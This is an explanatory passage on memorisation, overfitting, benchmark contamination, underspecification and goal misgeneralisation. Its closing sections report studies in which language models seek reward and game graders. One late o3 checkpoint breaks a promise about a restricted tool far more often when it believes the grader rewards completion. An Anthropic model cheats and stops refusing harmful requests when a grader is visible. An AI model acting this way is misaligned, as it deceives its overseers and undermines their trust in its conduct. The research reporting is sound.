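Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such exceptions in 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so a high probability for the whole passage is strong evidence of memorisation. The table shows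 how much of two novels lay in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Developers had trained all three models on both books. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, and Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection. As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after their training. In one such novel, no passage had a probability as high as one in 10^15, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

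Commercial models can also reproduce long passages, despite safeguards against it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

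Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 86%.

Studies of finished models cannot easily show why some passages are memorised and others aren't. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) investigated this by inserting chosen texts into training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. A text repeated a given number of times was memorised less strongly when the training data was larger, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the data. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while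 texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout.

The model with 8 billion weights also needed fewer copies than the one with 1 billion. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) likewise finds that larger transformers memorise after fewer presentations, and that large ones can memorise after just one. A single pass through the data therefore limits memorisation but does not prevent it.

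### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

A model that can recite a novel is not necessarily worse at other tasks, and memorising individual examples can even improve predictions. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that the best possible learner may have to memorise when the data contain many rare kinds of example. Suppose 10,000 training photographs of birds include 600 species that appear exactly twice. A standard estimate is that species appearing exactly *once* in training will make up about 2 × 600/10,000, or 12%, of new photographs. A learner that ignores single examples as possible errors has to guess on those 12%. A learner that memorises them all will also memorise some wrong labels, but these mostly affect new photographs that closely resemble the mislabelled ones.

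The argument depends on rare kinds of example together being common, and on a stored example being useful for other cases of its kind. Facts about people often meet both conditions. No rule predicts where someone was born, but one sentence stating it is enough to answer many later questions. When Wei and colleagues inserted varied paraphrases of invented biographies into the training data instead of exact copies, the models could give the personal details when prompted with wordings they had not seen, so they had memorised the facts and not just a fixed string of words.

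### Training on the same text many times

Overfitting returns when new text runs out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. Developers may therefore have to train on the same text for several epochs.

Early studies of repeating training data seemed to disagree. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text for about four epochs was nearly as good as training on fresh text. But Hernandez and colleagues had found in 2022 that repeating part of the data harmed models, and Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that the harm grew with model size.

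Chai and Xiong compared repeated training with single passes over different amounts of fresh text. If a model that reads a billion tokens twice does as well as one that reads 1.9 billion different tokens once, each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In their main experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh ones. After eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token was still about 0.65 for models trained on 300 tokens per weight, counting repeats, but zero or less for those trained on five. Compared with an equal amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by roughly

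0.02 × (extra epochs × weights / unique tokens)^1.07

bits per byte of text. For a model with 300 million weights and a billion unique tokens, the formula gives 0.018 after four epochs and 0.10 after sixteen. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text did worse than that single pass.

The formula also explains why the earlier studies disagreed about size. With a fixed amount of text, larger models have fewer tokens per weight, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed.

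Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, observed the classical overfitting curve on datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while the training loss kept falling.

The way these models are scored penalises memorising. Suppose a sentence continues with "dog" half the time and "cat" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% loses one bit on average. If the training text happened to say "dog" and the model learned to give it a probability of 99%, the model loses almost nothing when the word is "dog" and 6.6 bits when it is "cat", an average of about 3.3 bits. Its best guess is still right half the time, so its loss can rise sharply without a fall in accuracy.

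### Regularisation for repeated text

Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that this was far too weak for training on 200 million tokens. At that setting, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. The best weight decay ranged from 0.8 for their smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, and with these values each larger model did better than the last. Similarly, in linear regression, a well-chosen penalty removes the peak in double descent.

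Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 100 million tokens in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They reduced the loss of a model with 257 million weights from 3.88 to 3.42, mostly by increasing weight decay and retuning the other settings to match. Losses here use natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits per token. Hiding random parts of the input during some of the training helped a little more, lowering the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 3.347 to 3.317.

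*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measures the harm from repeating training data with a single coefficient. Changing the weight decay altered this coefficient by a factor of up to 29, while using a different collection of web text altered it by 5%. However, stronger weight decay made the model somewhat worse after a single epoch. Baron and colleagues fitted a rule for choosing the weight decay, which calls for about 58% more when the number of epochs doubles and about 32% more when the number of weights doubles.

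*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that removing weight decay severely harmed ordinary language models trained for 96 epochs on a billion tokens. Removing it had little effect on diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens.

An *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, also reduces overfitting. In the theoretical model that Yang, Miao and Bordelon analysed, the error of an ensemble of E models is

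shared error + (error of one model − shared error) / E,

where the shared error is the part that all the models have in common. When each model has just enough weights to fit its data, only the second term keeps growing late in training, so averaging four models cuts the growing part to a quarter. In their experiments with text, four models together reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for about the same amount of computation.

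These results suggest that gradient descent alone doesn't protect large language models from overfitting. The same kind of network, trained with the same optimiser, does well on fresh text but overfits when developers repeat a small collection too often. Some of the protection that researchers might credit to implicit bias comes from having plenty of data, and when data is scarce, developers have to rely more on an explicit penalty.

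### Bounds from compressed models

The Occam bounds for hypotheses with short descriptions also apply to language models. Wilson describes a procedure in which one trains a model with any optimiser, measures its training loss, compresses its weights into a file, and puts the size of that file into the bound. He cites work that obtained informative guarantees this way for models with billions of weights.

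Suppose a model with a billion weights compresses to 4 bits per weight, and its training text contains a trillion tokens. If the tokens were independent, its error rate in predicting the next token on new text would be at most 3.7 percentage points above its training error rate. This bound requires a loss with an upper limit. Log loss has none, but mixing a little uniform probability into each prediction gives it one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 10% uniform mixture, the loss cannot exceed about 19 bits, and the loss on new text would be at most about 0.7 bits per token above the training loss.

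However, tokens in real text are not independent. If the trillion tokens form a billion independent documents, using documents as the examples raises the permitted gap in the error rate from 3.7 points to 118, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues avoided this problem with a bound that treats tokens as the examples. Their bound covers new continuations of the contexts in the training text, which is a weaker guarantee than one about entirely new documents.

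A useful bound of this kind shows that a model is small relative to its data and therefore cannot have memorised most of that data. The model need not be simple in any absolute sense, and the compressed file in the example still has 4 billion bits. Even without compression, at 16 bits per weight, the permitted gap would be only 7.4 points, because there are so many more tokens than bits. For a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 200 million tokens, as in Kim's experiments, the permitted gap at 4 bits per weight would be over 300 points.

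Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unclear whether such guarantees explain how networks behave in practice. Like the bounds for image classifiers, these bounds do not explain why training finds compressible models.

### Leaked test questions and adaptation to benchmarks

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model's score can be too high because the questions leaked into its training data, or because developers adapted the model to the benchmark without training it on the questions.

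Wei and colleagues measured the effect of leaks by inserting test questions and their answers into the training data. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on the leaked questions in three benchmarks. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the models had memorised answers without getting better at the task. Training on 500 billion tokens weakened the effect on nearly all the tasks they tested.

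Leaks can even lower scores. The WinoGrande benchmark includes pairs of nearly identical sentences with different correct answers. Models that had seen one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on completely new questions, as one would expect if they repeated the stored answer. Changing a leaked question from multiple choice to filling in a blank also reduced accuracy, and the more copies the model had seen, the worse it did.

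Choosing between models by their test scores uses the test as training data, but the overfitting is limited when there are relatively few candidates. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 83%. Testing 10,000 versions raises that only to about 85%.

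Fresh test sets can reveal both problems. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost the same, and improvements on the old images came with slightly larger improvements on the new ones. Progress on ImageNet was therefore real despite years of reusing the test set, and the new images were probably just harder. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of school mathematics problems, GSM1k, to match the popular benchmark GSM8K. Some families of language models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little difference. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that leaks were part of the cause.

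New questions cannot reveal every kind of adaptation to a benchmark. Training a model on thousands of exercises in the benchmark's style may raise its score on both old and new questions. The model has then learned to answer questions of that style, and only a test in a different style can show whether the improvement extends beyond it.

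## Models with equal scores that behave differently on new kinds of input

A good score on held-out data can rule out memorising, but several different rules may get that score. They can give the same outputs on every input from the training source and different outputs on other inputs, just as "green" and "grue" both describe every emerald examined before 2030.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the rate b at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of b − 1/D per day, so only this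 difference can be estimated from early case counts. The difference is 0.3 both when b = 1.3 and D = 1 and when b = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 40%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

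### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. They then ran *stress tests*, which check a model on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Some tests used strongly distorted copies of the test images, and one used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

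| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 networks are usually about 11 points apart. The ordinary test scores poorly predicted which networks would do well on pixelated images. Two networks from the group gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

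The seed accounts for only a small part of the drop in score, though. Pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, and all 50 networks lost most of that amount. The networks may share a bias that causes this drop, or pixelation may have removed information they needed. D'Amour and colleagues regard variation between seeds as a conservative sign of underspecification, because retraining with new seeds produces only some of the models that would score equally well.

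D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in language models. They pretrained the model BERT five times, then trained each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. For each version, they also measured how strongly a pronoun's gender affected whether the model linked it to a given profession, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with similar scores relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set.

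A model can also fail on new kinds of input because a misleading feature improves its accuracy on the original kind. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so the most accurate model for images from that source would use them, whatever its random seed. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that ignores the misleading feature can score just as well, and a suitable stress test can identify that model.

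### Simple features and fragile ones

If the inductive bias strongly favours one of the rules that fit, changing the seed makes little difference. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to test which rule networks favour. Each image in one dataset joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing a 0 with a car in the first class and a 1 with a truck in the second. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

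Networks of four modern designs were trained on 50,000 of the combined images, and all reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then shuffled the photographs so that they no longer matched the classes, and the networks' answers did not change. When they shuffled the digits instead, accuracy fell to chance. The networks had learned to classify the images by the digit alone, ignoring the cars and trucks. A feature like the digit, which predicts the label in training but isn't what the developers wanted the network to use, is often called a *shortcut*.

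Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. A simple feature separates the classes with a single threshold, while a complex one alternates between them several times. Networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complex ones predicted the label equally well. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used the simple one and got about 95% on test data, although networks trained without it reached 100%. They fitted more than 98% of the training examples, so they apparently memorised most of the simple feature's exceptions instead of switching to the complex features.

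The preference for simple functions helps explain why networks do not merely memorise, and it also favours some rules that generalise over others. The favoured rule may not be the one the developers intended. In the combined images, reading the digit works very well on new images from the same source, and the labels do not show that it is the wrong rule.

These datasets are artificial, and real photographs rarely offer one perfect feature that is much simpler than the rest. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work used partly synthetic data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in real data. It rigorously defines simplicity bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues had also proved that, on data with one simple and one slightly more complex feature, such networks trained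 by gradient descent rely almost entirely on the simple one, even though a wide margin requires using both. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, averaging several networks did not remove the bias.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent this way on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few sequences of moves would not be enough. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

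In every training level, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal did not.

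The agent had a second component, the *critic*, which estimated future reward during training. It gave the highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials, which suggests that it was not heading for the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

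Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and that agent could collect coins anywhere. The rule "go right, except in these levels" would also have earned full reward, but the agent would have had to memorise the exceptions. Once the data included levels in which "go right" failed, the inductive bias against memorising favoured the intended rule.

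Varying the training data a little isn't always enough to rule out a rival rule. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese scattered over larger and larger areas around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. Developers also have to think of the rival rule before they can vary the data to exclude it. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, though its training data gave no reason to prefer colour to shape. In the original CoinRun experiment, the agent didn't ignore the coin completely, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

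### When accuracy carries over

Researchers designed the stress tests and altered games to expose failures. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) instead compared a wide range of models on data from their training source and data from other sources. The datasets included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs of wildlife. Models that did better on data from their training source usually did better on the other data too, and this relationship was strong across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for classifying tissue samples.

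*CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy as images gradually changed. Their better accuracy on ordinary images explained this advantage, and the number of weights explained nothing further.

Miller's results are compatible with D'Amour's because the comparisons differ. If one classifier scores 90% on ordinary images and another scores 70%, the first will probably also do better on unusual ones. We can infer little from this about two classifiers that both score 76%, the case D'Amour and colleagues created. A strong correlation is also compatible with a large drop in accuracy. If every model loses about 40 points on new data, their ranking stays the same, and any shortcut they all share remains.

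Models with higher accuracy on the training source can even be less accurate elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that this can happen when wrong labels are combined with many irrelevant features. The linear model that used its 10,000 weak features to fit ten wrong labels shows how. It predicts well on new data from the same source, but suppose another source shifts every weak feature by 0.002, a fifth of its size, in whichever direction lowers the prediction. The output for an example labelled +1 then falls from about 0.79 to below zero, so the model misclassifies nearly all examples of that class. If the model had been trained without the wrong labels, the same kind of shift would lower the output by less than 0.02.

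Such a shift has to match the weights of a particular model. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a similar case in very wide networks with random, fixed first layers. A small shift aimed at one network could triple its error while barely changing the error of another, equally accurate network. Overfitting that is harmless on one source of data may therefore be harmful on another.

### When a grader gives the score

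Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming. A *grader*, usually automated, scores each answer. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this to CoinRun. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may seek reward as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, as in the arguments about scheming.

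To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and users. They trained two copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used a given style to see whose preference the model followed. Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a helpful model might infer that users wanted the same thing.

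The researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to satisfy users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which one each version had learned to satisfy. They then applied it to models from several stages of a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations combined, models from later stages favored the grader more, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

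*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot complete its task without that tool.

| Stage of training | Broken promises when the grader is said to reward completion | Broken promises when the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
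| Late | 87% | 9% |

A developer who tested the late model only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. At the early stage, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but the gap between the model's rates under the two beliefs still grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

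The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so it is unclear which features of OpenAI's training run produced it.

### Whether more varied training helps

Varying the levels worked in CoinRun because an agent that always went right lost reward whenever the coin was elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the same remedy works against reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full reward in every new environment, so training on more environments doesn't penalise it.

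More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of these. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, that trick can earn reward only 100 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn it 10,000 times.

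*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward, if it happens to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a polite phrase, and these happen to average a reward of 0.6 while the others average 0.5. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the polite share rises from 50% to about 55% in one round, even though the reward doesn't depend on politeness. In a small simulated system, traits became more common when they correlated positively with the quality of an action and rarer when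 they correlated negatively.

The argument about variety is incomplete. Variety favours strategies that work across environments over local tricks, but "do what the user intends" is also such a strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over the intended behaviour. Mistakes by the grader can favour reward-seeking. If 2% of tasks reward a wrong answer, a reward-seeking model can collect the reward on those tasks, while a model that follows the user's intention loses it. In CoinRun, a similar share of unusual levels was enough to change what the agent pursued, though those levels favoured the intended goal.

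Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, to see what effect faulty tasks have. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it in the prompt that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A model that always cheats and one that cheats only when graded would score equally well on the training tasks, and this model seems to have learned something closer to the second behavior.

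In another experiment, with the opposite outcome, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects and to praise Hitler. But when the training requests explained that the code was for a cybersecurity class, the model could learn to write it without becoming harmful in general.
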